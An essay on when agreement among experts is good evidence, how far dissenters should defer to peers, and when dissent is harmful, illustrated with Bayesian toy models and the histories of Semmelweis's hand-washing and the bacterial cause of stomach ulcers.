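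This kind of evidence also has a limit, because even a real expert is wrong one time in ten. However many good judges vouch for X, the odds that X is right can't rise above 9 to 1. Three independent experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time give odds of 12.7 to 1 the other way. So even if a leader had eight followers who judge well, the combined odds would still favour the three experts, though only by about 1.4 to 1.

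Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their conclusion from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues are competent. This seems a good reply to anyone who dismisses a field because few of its members have checked the central result themselves, but it does not support a guru whose disciples chose him because they liked his conclusions.

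### Experts who share a method

Experts can be dependent without copying anyone. Barnett imagines that Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the bird's strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a chicken is female, and all the others say that it is male. Barnett thinks an onlooker should be undecided, since one of the two methods has failed and each is equally likely to be the one that did. He counts experts as completely dependent if someone who knew how they work could have been certain in advance that they would agree.

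Barnett was replying to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who had argued that even a wholly dependent opinion carries weight if its holder has thought critically about the source. The chicken case is a problem for her view, because each of the millions may have thought as critically as she requires.

Wright (2024) similarly argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that ten identical experts deciding separately are like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. Wright also found a gap in Finnur Dellsén's earlier proof that agreement is more reliable among experts who make up their own minds. The proof assumes that a more independent group and a less independent one are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Less independent groups agree more often in general, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If the two groups were instead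 equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the less independent group's agreement would be more reliable.

Wright concludes that statistical independence among experts is not by itself evidence that their view is true. Independence is valuable when experts with different skills look for different faults, because a false hypothesis is then less likely to pass all their checks. Some influence between experts can also help, since two specialists working together may rule out an alternative that neither could rule out alone.

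A shared source of error limits what any majority can prove. Suppose a whole field depends on one instrument that has a one in ten chance of being badly miscalibrated. If it works, 70 per cent of the experts reach the right answer, and if it doesn't, 70 per cent reach the wrong one. A layperson who sees that 70 per cent favour a claim cannot tell which has happened, so the odds that the claim is true are 9 to 1 whether the field has a hundred members or a million. *Odds Law* proves the general result that a large enough majority still reaches the truth if shared circumstances only add noise. But if those circumstances can make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right, some risk of a mistaken majority remains however many people vote.

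### Why some dissent can be reassuring

If agreement is weaker evidence when experts copy one another, unanimity may be a bad sign. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a consensus with some dissent is often stronger evidence for a theory than unanimity. He starts from conformity experiments, in which the pressure to agree is by far the strongest when everyone else agrees and falls sharply as soon as anybody dissents. Scientists feel this pressure too. In the early twentieth century, several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a form of radiation that did not exist, presumably because the eminent René Blondlot had announced their discovery.

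Dellsén defines groupthink, G, as the hypothesis that once a majority accepted a theory T, virtually all the other experts adopted it uncritically. A layperson already knows that a majority accepts T and then learns the exact split, E. The likelihood ratio of that split is

[P(E | G)P(G) + P(E | T, not-G)(1 − P(G))] / [P(E | G)P(G) + P(E | not-T, not-G)(1 − P(G))]

Dellsén takes the logarithm of the ratio, which changes the scale but not the order. The groupthink term is the same in the numerator and the denominator, because experts who just follow the majority vote the same way whether the theory is true or false. The larger that term is, the closer the ratio is to 1.

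In one toy case there are 100 experts, and the layperson knows that at least 51 accept the theory. If there is no groupthink, each of the other 49 has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a true theory and a 10 per cent chance of accepting a false one. The layperson gives groupthink a prior probability of 1 per cent and expects it to produce lopsided votes. The theory is then most strongly confirmed when 95 experts accept it. Acceptance by all 100 confirms it about as strongly as acceptance by 86.

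This is because 49 fallible experts rarely all get something right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, all 49 accept a true theory only 0.6 per cent of the time, while exactly 44 accept it 18 per cent of the time. Suppose that groupthink produces a vote of 100 with probability 20 per cent and a vote of 95 with probability 5 per cent (my illustrative figures, not Dellsén's). The table below gives the resulting likelihood ratios, with a second row for more reliable experts.

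| Chance that each expert accepts a true theory | Likelihood ratio if 95 accept | Likelihood ratio if all 100 accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 367 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 303 |

So the result depends heavily on how fallible the experts are. When they are right 99 per cent of the time, five dissenters among 49 are a surprise, and unanimity is much the better sign. Dellsén proves a general condition for cases where independent experts would hardly ever agree on a false theory. Consensus is stronger evidence than unanimity exactly when

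P(consensus | T, not-G) / P(unanimity | T, not-G) > P(consensus | G) / P(unanimity | G)

In the first row of the table, the left side is about 32 and the right side is 0.25. In the second row, the left side falls to 0.0002.

Dellsén accepts that the argument does not cover questions on which experts could hardly be mistaken, such as whether bacteria cause tuberculosis. He applies it to human-caused climate change and suggests that 97 per cent agreement is plausibly a better reason to believe in it than 100 per cent would be. But as evidence accumulates, experts become less likely to be mistaken and the remaining dissent becomes less reassuring, which may already be true of climate change to some extent.

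The condition that independent experts hardly ever agree on a false theory is also doubtful, because experts can share methods and misleading data. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the evidence misleads the whole field, making each expert as likely to accept a false theory as they would normally be to accept a true one, the ratio for 95 acceptances drops from 367 to 78. The presence of five dissenters is a sign that the other 95 were free to disagree, but not that the data were sound.

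Dissent can also be bought. If a tobacco company would always find five scientists to deny that smoking is harmful, their denials are no sign that the rest of the field thinks independently, because they would have appeared whether or not it does. Dellsén is right that such dissenters shouldn't weaken confidence in the consensus, but they shouldn't strengthen it either. Disagreement on neighbouring questions may be a better sign of independent thinking. Dellsén has argued that climate scientists' disputes about the precise mechanisms of warming make their agreement on its cause more credible, since the disputes suggest that they use varied lines of evidence.

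### How many dissenters to expect

People who reject a consensus often point to a scientist who agrees with them, but a large field will have dissenters whether or not it is right. If each of *N* experts independently has a probability *r* of rejecting a true claim, the probability of at least one dissenter is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

If a claim is true and each of 1,000 experts independently has a 1 per cent chance of rejecting it, the chance that at least one rejects it is 99.996 per cent, and the expected number of dissenters is ten. At least one dissenter would also be practically certain if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio of "at least one expert disagrees" is therefore almost exactly 1, so a layperson who hears only that learns almost nothing about whether the claim is true.

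The rate of dissent is informative. Suppose that 30 per cent of the experts would reject the claim if it were false. Then 10 dissenters among 1,000 strongly favour the claim and 300 strongly favour the dissenters. If the experts are independent, the balance tips at about 93. Anyone doing this sum needs to know how much dissent true claims usually attract, which surveys of scientists can help to measure. (The "surprisingly popular" method of pooling judgements makes a related comparison, by choosing the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.)

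It also matters who the dissenters are. Suppose the claim rests on one difficult set of data, which only 12 of the 1,000 experts have studied. If the ten dissenters are all among the other 988, they are probably the few holdouts found on most questions. If they are ten of the 12, and everyone else has taken the claim on trust from the remaining two, the independent judges favour the dissenters by a margin of eight. At 70 per cent reliability, that makes the odds nearly 900 to 1 for a view that 99 per cent of the field rejects. The count is ten dissenters out of a thousand in both cases. Real cases are seldom so clean, partly because people who already doubt a result are more likely to examine the data.

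### When to act on a minority view

A precaution is worth taking when the chance that the minority is right exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert. If it costs 1 and would avert a loss of 20, the threshold is 5 per cent. If it would avert only half of that loss, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent.

When experts are independent, a small majority is enough to push the minority's chance of being right below 5 per cent. Starting from even odds, with experts who are right 70 per cent of the time, a majority that leads by three leaves the minority a 7 per cent chance, which justifies the precaution, and a lead of four leaves it 3 per cent, which doesn't. In the nine-to-three case, the minority's chance is 0.6 per cent if the nine are independent and 84 per cent if they are followers, so finding out which they are is much more useful than finding a tenth expert.

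A shared source of error can decide the matter however many experts are on each side. In the field with the doubtful instrument, the minority's chance of being right never falls below 10 per cent, so the precaution is worth taking even if the majority has millions of experts. An independent test of the instrument could change that, but more experts using the same instrument could not.

The harm a precaution may do has to be counted against it. A patient who refuses a vaccine because a few doctors call it dangerous gives up protection against a disease if the majority is right. Small losses also add up over many warnings. Someone who loses 1 on each of a hundred such precautions, when only one of the warnings is right, has lost 100 to avoid losing 20.

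## When an expert should keep dissenting

A dissenting expert, unlike a layperson, has weighed the evidence and concluded that most colleagues are wrong about it. The expert then has to decide how much those colleagues' disagreement should count against that conclusion.

Philosophers usually begin with a disagreement between only two people. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two doctors who examine the same patient, read the same literature and discuss the case. Two theories could explain the symptoms. The first doctor is 65 per cent confident in theory A, which is simpler, and the second is 65 per cent confident in theory B, which fits the data a little better. The treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. Christensen argues that the first doctor cannot admit that his colleague's opinion is just as reasonable as his own and still prescribe that treatment. He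 has to find a fault in her reasoning or move towards her view.

### Giving a colleague equal weight

Philosophers who recommend moving are called conciliatory. On the strictest conciliatory view, the equal weight view, someone who disagrees with an epistemic peer should think the peer equally likely to be right. A person's epistemic peer is someone they would expect, before a dispute, to be right as often as they are when the two disagree. If the two doctors are peers, both end up at 50 per cent.

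Elga (2006) defends the view in *Reflection and Disagreement* with an example about horse races. Two friends judge a long series of races without learning the results. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, each could reasonably be 70 per cent sure of being right. After a hundred disagreements, each could be more than 99.99 per cent sure of having been right in most of them, and so of being the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because neither friend has found out who won any of the races.

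People may still discount a peer's opinion for reasons that don't depend on the disputed reasoning. Elga mentions a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. In Christensen's restaurant example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic calculate each diner's share of the bill as $43 and $45, and they should be about equally confident in both answers. But if one says $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can dismiss it. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. Similarly, a scientist can discount her colleagues' opinion if she finds that their samples were contaminated and that they never checked, but not on the grounds that anyone who rejects her result must be careless.

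One worry is that the equal weight view would leave people with no opinions on anything controversial. Elga replies that people have few real peers on such questions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion.

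Experts can more easily justify holding firm when their whole picture of a field is unorthodox. A biologist who rejects evolution and most of genetics might count no other biologist as a peer, and so would not have to move toward the consensus at all. A biologist who accepts everything in the field except a single result would have to move a long way. Outsiders, however, have much more reason to listen to the second biologist.

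### Keeping hold of the evidence

The strongest objection to the equal weight view is probably that it makes the original evidence irrelevant. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) imagines two peers with the same evidence, one 80 per cent confident in a hypothesis and the other 20 per cent. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50. But suppose the evidence actually supports 20 per cent. The person who read it correctly then has to move as far as the one who misread it. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30 per cent, but two colleagues misjudge it and arrive at 70 and 90. They settle on 80, which the equal weight view counts as reasonable.

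Kelly once defended a steadfast view, on which someone who has judged the evidence correctly need not change their mind at all when a peer disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), he argued in 2005 that a peer's belief is evidence about what the data support but not about the disputed claim itself. He also thought that counting the belief alongside the data would count the data twice. The main difficulty is that people who misread the evidence can feel just as sure as people who read it correctly, so both will think they are entitled to stand firm.

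Kelly later gave up the strict version. His total evidence view counts both the data and the peers' opinions, so in his first example both people should end up between 20 and 50 per cent. He illustrates the view with a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to her colleagues separately, so that they don't influence one another, and they all say it is unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less confident, even though her proof is sound.

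Kelly thinks that as more independent peers give their opinions, those opinions eventually outweigh the evidence they all started from. Elga likewise accepts that the judgements of 99 peers who assessed a question independently should far outweigh one person's. They therefore give nearly the same advice to a lone expert whose colleagues have all checked the argument.

An expert should give more weight to the evidence, relative to colleagues' opinions, when few of those colleagues have checked it. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. If they mostly took their views from their teachers, Cohen can learn very little about the distinction by counting them. A dissenter should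 therefore find out how many colleagues have read the argument and what they think is wrong with it.

Many able philosophers reject the conciliatory view, so the view itself seems to require its defenders to be less sure of it. Christensen told the magazine 3:16 AM that he was less sure of it, but suspected he was still a bit more confident than it allows.

### Modesty among informed outsiders

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, argued in a 2017 essay, *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, that non-experts who reject a consensus should hardly ever rely on their own verdict, even if they have read a good deal about the question. In 2018 Lewis debated this with Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, at a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can.

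Lewis thinks people should work out which groups of experts are relevant, weigh them by their likely accuracy, and adopt the resulting idealised consensus. They should give their own impression no more weight than that of anyone else who knows as much. Suppose a stranger says he spent two hours on the web and concluded, against specialists who have studied the question for years, that Iraq has no chemical weapons. Most people would barely change their minds. Lewis argues that they should be no more impressed if they did the searching themselves.

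Habryka agreed with much of this in principle but thought it was often bad advice in practice, because people have to decide who the experts are. Lewis himself pointed out that philosophers lean towards atheism while philosophers of religion lean towards theism, and admitted that people can pick whichever group gives the answer they want.

Habryka also thought that some fields deserve much more deference than others. Someone who claims to have disproved the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets, is almost certainly wrong, because mathematicians have proved that it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms. But he would have given an acquaintance who disagreed with the CIA about Iraq a 20 or 30 per cent chance of being right, because he knew of no large group of experts who reliably got such questions right. He cited "superforecasters", people without specialist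 knowledge who have often predicted political events better than specialists. Lewis replied that modesty means deferring to whoever has the best record, and that most people who feel sure of their own judgement are not superforecasters.

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that how likely experts are to be wrong as a group depends on their incentives. It is hard to beat the market price of a large company's shares, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. But central bankers don't get rich by setting a better policy. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he believed that events after the bank changed course in 2013 vindicated them.

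Lewis responds to accusations of bias by asking why the critic should be any less biased. Even a drug company with a strong motive to mislead finds it easier to sell a drug that works. Yudkowsky's test is a good reason to trust an institution less, but it doesn't show which policy is right. In his own example, the policy came from other economists. An informed outsider has much better grounds for choosing between groups of experts than for rejecting all of them.

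Lewis and Habryka came closest to agreeing about learning and research. Habryka said that a student who politely accepts every strange theorem will not become a great mathematician, and Lewis agreed that people who want to advance a field have to form their own views. They can keep two opinions, one about how the arguments look to them and one about what is probably true given everyone else's judgement. Lewis complained that most people, if pressed on what is probably true, answer with how the arguments look to them.

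### Working on improbable ideas

In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the classic argument for having some scientists work on the less promising idea. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, who can either use X-rays or build models by guesswork. If each chemist picks the method more likely to succeed, they all pick the same one, even though the last few to join add almost nothing to its chance of success.

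Suppose 100 chemists trying to find a molecule's structure would have a 65 per cent chance of success if they all used X-rays. If 80 used X-rays and 20 built models, the X-ray group would have a 64 per cent chance and the model-builders a 15 per cent chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − (0.36 × 0.85), or 69 per cent. The 20 can therefore be right to build models even if they all think X-rays are the better method.

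Kitcher also showed that ambition can produce such a split. Suppose one randomly chosen member of the successful group gets the credit. If 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.65 per cent chance of getting it, while each of 20 model-builders would have a 0.75 per cent chance, so some will switch to model-building. Once 80 are left using X-rays, each has a 0.8 per cent chance and no longer has a reason to switch.

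In Kitcher's model, everyone already knows how promising each method is. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who have to find this out as they go. There are two treatments, one slightly better than the other, and the model works as follows:

1. Each scientist starts with a hunch about how good each treatment is.
2. Each tries the treatment they currently think better on a batch of patients.
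3. Each shares the results with the colleagues they are in touch with.
4. Everyone updates by Bayes' theorem on the results they have seen and returns to step 2.

Nobody collects data on a treatment that nobody favours, so a group that abandons the better treatment never discovers its mistake. Suppose ten scientists are testing a new treatment that cures 55 per cent of patients, while the old one is known to cure 50 per cent. Each treats 20 patients, and they will drop the new treatment if it cures fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is a 7 per cent chance that bad luck in the first round makes them all drop it for good. If each relies only on their own 20 patients, each has a 25 per cent chance of dropping it, but the chance that all ten do is about one in a million. Any who still favour it can keep testing it and later persuade their colleagues to resume using it.

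Zollman ran simulations with the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers in mind. Groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, though they took longer. Strong initial opinions had a similar effect because they kept scientists testing for longer. But when scientists both had strong initial opinions and were poorly connected, the group could stay divided for too long.

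The result depends heavily on the numbers. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small batches of data and nearly equal treatments. If each of the ten scientists treats 200 patients instead of 20, pooling all their data leaves about a three in a million chance of dropping the better treatment after the first round. In this model, dissenters therefore have good reason to continue when the evidence is thin and noisy, but much less reason when trials are large.

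### Why experts should judge for themselves

Dellsén points out that the reasoning about peers pushes scientists towards conformity. By that reasoning, dissenters should become less confident, and scientists who already hold the consensus view should become more confident when they learn how many others hold it. He still argues that experts should not automatically defer to one another on questions in their own field, because laypeople rely on agreement among experts. Although Wright found a gap in the proof of this argument, deference can still do harm.

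The 101 experts in the earlier example are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their majority is almost always right if they judge independently. Suppose instead that they announce their opinions one after another. Each gives every earlier announcement the same weight as their own judgement, and goes with their own judgement if there is a tie. Once one side leads by two, the next expert joins it regardless of their own judgement, and so does everyone after that. The field ends up almost unanimous, but it is right only 84 per cent of the time.

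Each expert who defers is acting sensibly, because deferring raises their chance of being right from 70 to 84 per cent. But it misleads laypeople, who think they are hearing from a hundred experts when they are really hearing from the first few. Habryka was worried about this kind of cascade when he criticised modesty. Experts can avoid it by reporting both of the opinions Lewis distinguishes, so that colleagues and laypeople can count the one formed before deferring. They can still listen to one another's arguments, since the harm in the example comes from copying verdicts.

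### Dissent that does harm

In 2015 Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed four conditions that are together enough to make dissent harmful to knowledge. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, lists them:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
- The research protects producers from risk at the public's expense.
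- The risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different people.

The research that tobacco companies funded to cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer meets all four conditions. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann objected that the last two conditions miss other clear cases, since people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or question the safety of childhood vaccines are working against the drug companies' interests. They also doubted the second condition, because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, and one may see a signal where the other sees noise.

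Miller replaces the four conditions with three, any one of which makes dissent inappropriate. The first is that the view was produced or adopted by a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying. The second is that acting on it would distribute the risks of error unfairly. The third is that the dissenters use standards of evidence under which they could not learn anything, or which rule out an unwelcome result in advance. For example, in 2001 an industry researcher tested maize genetically modified to contain a toxin against rootworm. Almost all the ladybirds that ate it had died after eight days. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybirds.

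The third condition is the most useful because it identifies a fault in the research itself. The first is weaker, since a lobbyist may be promoting a true claim. Miller replies that value judgements shape scientific claims, so bad value judgements lead to bad claims. That may be true when deciding how much evidence of harm to require, but lobbying after a study is finished does not change its data.

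The second condition is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about what is dangerous. Some people who deny that HIV causes AIDS say that the drugs cause the symptoms, so they would say that treatment exposes patients to an unfair risk. Thabo Mbeki based public health policy on the dissenters' view when he was president of South Africa. Miller proposes assessing the risks using whichever view is more likely to be knowledge-based. That gives the right answer about HIV, but someone has to judge which side is probably right before they can call the dissent inappropriate.

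De Melo-Martín and Intemann think that a satisfactory test must catch harmful dissent while sparing legitimate dissent, and that nobody has found one. Miller thinks his own test can help, but agrees that it may be better to tackle the causes of bad dissent than the dissenters. Ordinary rules can address some of those causes. Without deciding who counts as a dissenter, a journal can reject a study that stopped just before the ladybirds were due to die, and require authors to disclose who paid them. It can apply the same rules to papers that support the majority.

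### What a dissenter may fairly claim

Support for research is the easiest thing for a dissenter to claim. A dissenter who wants a grant only has to persuade people that another researcher would achieve more by working on the idea than by joining the majority, even if the idea is probably wrong. The model-builders, for example, had a 15 per cent chance of success and deserved about a fifth of the chemists. The case for support gets weaker each time the idea fails a good test.

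A dissenter with new data or an unanswered objection can also claim a hearing, meaning that specialists read the argument and say what is wrong with it, or that a panel publishes a minority report. A dissenter who has received a detailed reply has to answer it before asking for another hearing.

An expert needs strong reasons to keep believing a view that most of the field rejects. Dissenters can reasonably do so if few colleagues have examined the argument independently, or if those colleagues have skipped a decisive check, though the disagreement should still lower their confidence. Laypeople have only the dissenter's word against the field's, so a dissenter can fairly ask them to believe the view only once colleagues who have examined the argument start to change their minds. Until then, a dissenter who speaks in public should say that most of the field disagrees.

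## Minority views in biology and medicine that were later accepted

In each of the four cases below, a few people disagreed with the prevailing view in their field, and most of the field later accepted at least part of their argument. The cases help show what specialists needed to see before they changed their minds, and how long that took. They don't show how often dissenters win, because people remember these cases only because the dissenters won.

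### Hand-washing in Vienna

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. From 1841 to 1846 about 10 per cent of the women admitted to the first clinic died, compared with about 4 per cent in the second. Most of the deaths were from childbed fever, which doctors now recognise as a bacterial infection.

Doctors at the time blamed childbed fever on an "epidemic" influence in the air and many other causes. In 1855 the Viennese obstetrician Carl Braun listed 30 possible causes, including the shock of delivery, emotional disturbance, mistakes in diet, chills, and poor ventilation (Carter, 1985, *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*). Doctors had some reason to believe in many causes, because they defined a disease by its symptoms or by what they found at autopsy, and the same symptoms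 can arise in many ways. Deaths in the first clinic were also about twice as frequent in winter as in summer, which seemed to fit an influence in the air.

Ignaz Semmelweis, a young doctor from Budapest, became assistant physician in the first clinic in 1846 and had to explain why more women died of childbed fever there than in the second clinic. The clinics shared the same weather, and the hospital assigned women to one or the other by the day and hour they arrived. The authorities had made the clinics exchange wards, but the first clinic still had more deaths. In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student cut him with a scalpel during an autopsy, and the damage to his body looked like that of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the autopsy room to the women they examined, while the student midwives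 did no autopsies. In mid-May he made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the first clinic's death rates from his figures.

| Period | Deaths | Women admitted | Death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 2,117 | 18,793 | 11.3% |
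| November 1846 to March 1847 | 75 | 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 57 | 312 | 18.3% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 (chlorine washing) | 122 | 6,189 | 2.0% |

The second row is a problem for Semmelweis's theory because the rate fell before anyone washed with chlorine. He answered that another doctor had held his post in those months and that this doctor and his students rarely did autopsies. When Semmelweis returned and resumed dissecting, the rate jumped to 18 per cent. Stang and colleagues compare this sequence to taking a patient off a suspect drug and then giving it again.

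Critics could still reasonably suspect that the fall in deaths was due to chance, because the clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from under 1 per cent to 31 per cent in the six years before the washing began. The first published results strengthened that suspicion. In December 1847 Semmelweis's ally Ferdinand von Hebra compared a rate of 2.45 per cent since June with an earlier 18 per cent, but the 18 per cent came from April and May alone, the two worst months of the year. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, compared the first five months of 1847 with the last seven and found a fall only from 5.6 to 3 per cent. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, think the 5.6 rests on a misprint, 912 births in a month that probably had 312, and that the correct figure is 7.8.

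Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, argue that the main objection to the doctrine, at least in continental Europe, was that epidemics of childbed fever come and go. They translated an 1850 editorial from a Paris medical journal in which the writer raised this objection even after seeing the results for all of 1848. By then the objection was weak. Between January 1841 and May 1847, the monthly death rate at Semmelweis's clinic had never stayed below 5 per cent for more than four months running. After hand washing began, it stayed below 5 per cent for 21 months, and in 1848 his clinic and the hospital's other maternity clinic had the same rate, 1.3 per cent.

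Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen (not the philosopher cited earlier), also thought the traces of matter under a doctor's fingernails were far too small to kill anybody. That would be a good argument about most poisons, but it fails for bacteria because they multiply. Neither Levy nor Semmelweis was thinking of bacteria.

From 1850 Semmelweis claimed that every case of childbed fever came from decaying animal matter, and many obstetricians objected. As Carter points out, the claim was false as long as "childbed fever" meant a set of symptoms and lesions, because several different disorders can produce them. Semmelweis avoided this problem by defining the disease as fever caused by absorbing decaying matter, which one critic called a verbal trick. The critics were right about the term as they used it, but doctors later came to define infections by their causes too, which served them much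 better than defining them by symptoms.

Philosophers of science have long held up Semmelweis as a model reasoner, which makes his rejection puzzling. Dana Tulodziecki, in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), sees no puzzle, because she thinks he reasoned much less well than his admirers assume. She thinks he was rejected partly because he had already insisted twice, without success, that he had found the only cause. Kadar and Croft reply that he never published an earlier version. He did widen his account of where the matter he blamed for the disease came from. In October 1847, eleven of twelve women fell ill after examiners came to them from a woman with an infected cancer of the womb, so he ordered washing before every examination. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, also defends his reasoning. Kadar and Croft seem to be right about the sequence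 of events, but that doesn't support the claim of a single cause. Semmelweis insisted both that washing saved lives, for which he had good evidence, and that the disease had only one cause, for which his evidence was much weaker.

Not all of Semmelweis's opponents gave up the washing. Braun replaced him in the first clinic in 1849 and fought his theory for the rest of his own career. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, counted the deaths in the clinic under Braun. Up to the end of 1853, there were about 66 more than there would have been at Semmelweis's rate. At the 1846 rate, there would have been about 2,200 more. They infer that Braun kept up the washing, as he said he did. Lynøe and colleagues think the clinic continued it only half-heartedly, and its death rate did reach 9.1 per cent in 1854, but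 the second clinic's rate also rose that year, to 6.2 per cent.

No single result settled the dispute. In 1863 Carl Mayrhofer, an assistant of Braun's, described microbes in the discharges of women with childbed fever, and rabbits he injected with them died of a similar disease. The next year Joseph Späth, who ran the second clinic and had once opposed Semmelweis, wrote that every obstetrician now believed Semmelweis was right, whatever they might say. Semmelweis died in an asylum in 1865. Louis Pasteur grew the bacterium responsible from a patient's blood about 30 years after the washing began. By Späth's account, obstetricians took 17 years to accept that contaminated hands were the main danger. They never accepted decaying matter as the cause, because germ theory replaced that explanation. Semmelweis himself had shown no interest in microbes.

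### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. In the mid-twentieth century ulcers were common and sometimes fatal. According to the science blog Absolutely Maybe, perhaps 10 per cent of people in developed countries had one, and a tenth of those had surgery. Doctors blamed stomach acid and thought that stress and smoking made ulcers worse. They had good reasons to blame acid. Ulcers hardly ever occur in people whose stomachs make none, and acid-reducing drugs such as cimetidine healed most ulcers within weeks, though the ulcers usually came back when the patient stopped taking the drug.

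Doctors also thought that bacteria could not live in the stomach's acid. A few pathologists had reported spiral bacteria there, and in 1940 two Americans, Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron, found them in more than a third of 35 stomachs that surgeons had partly removed. In 1954 Eddy Palmer took biopsies from 1,180 people, found no such bacteria, and concluded that earlier researchers had seen contamination from the mouth. He had not used the silver stain that shows these bacteria clearly, but his large sample made the result look decisive. Zollman treats Palmer's study as the kind of unlucky early result that, in his model, makes a field drop the better theory.

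Some doctors never fully abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958 and believed he had cured thousands, but he ran no controlled trial, and a disciplinary committee fined him. In 1975 two British researchers saw spiral bacteria in 80 per cent of their gastric ulcer specimens. When they tried to culture the bacteria, they grew a different species, probably a contaminant. They also noticed that a drug could heal an ulcer without reducing the inflammation around it.

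In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began finding bacteria now named *Helicobacter pylori* in biopsies from inflamed stomachs. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him in 1981. They failed to grow the bacteria until a holiday weekend in 1982, when the laboratory left the cultures in the incubator longer than usual. In the *Lancet* in 1984, they reported finding the bacteria in 58 of 100 patients who had come for a stomach examination, including all 13 who had duodenal ulcers.

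A specialist would first notice that many carriers had no ulcer, since only about 30 of the 100 patients had an ulcer of any kind. Marshall and Warren had shown that the bacteria and ulcers tend to occur together, but they still had to show that one caused the other. The bacteria may have settled in tissue that acid had already damaged. Marshall and Warren also had not explained why most carriers stay well.

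Marshall had no animal to test the idea on, because his attempts to infect piglets had failed. In July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation, he had an assistant scrape two dishes of the bacteria into beef broth and drank the mixture. An earlier biopsy had shown that his stomach was healthy. Within days he had nausea and vomiting, and a second biopsy showed the bacteria and an inflamed stomach lining (gastritis). This answered, at least for one man, the objection that the bacteria colonise only damaged tissue. Marshall did not develop an ulcer, so the experiment left open whether the bacteria cause ulcers.

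Treatment trials persuaded the field. If the bacteria cause ulcers, rather than merely living in damaged tissue, killing them should stop the ulcers from coming back. In 1988 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues reported on 100 patients with duodenal ulcers. Within a year the ulcer returned in 84 per cent of the patients who still had the bacteria after treatment, and in 21 per cent of those who had got rid of them. This comparison was not conclusive, because patients who clear an infection may differ in other ways from those who don't.

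Later trials removed it by randomly assigning patients to treatments and comparing the assigned groups. In an Austrian trial that Enno Hentschel and colleagues published in 1993, all the patients took the same acid-reducing drug, and half also took two antibiotics while the rest took placebos. Over the following year, ulcers returned in 4 of 50 patients on antibiotics and 42 of 49 on placebos. David Graham and colleagues in Texas had found nearly as large a difference the year before. Acid still mattered, and painkillers such as aspirin were found to cause many of the ulcers in people without the bacteria, but neither fact could explain the relapses.

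In February 1994, a panel at a US National Institutes of Health consensus conference heard the evidence and issued a joint statement. It recommended antibiotics for every ulcer patient infected with Helicobacter pylori, including those with a first ulcer, but not for people who had only indigestion, because the evidence for treating them was poor. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering the bacterium and its role in ulcers.

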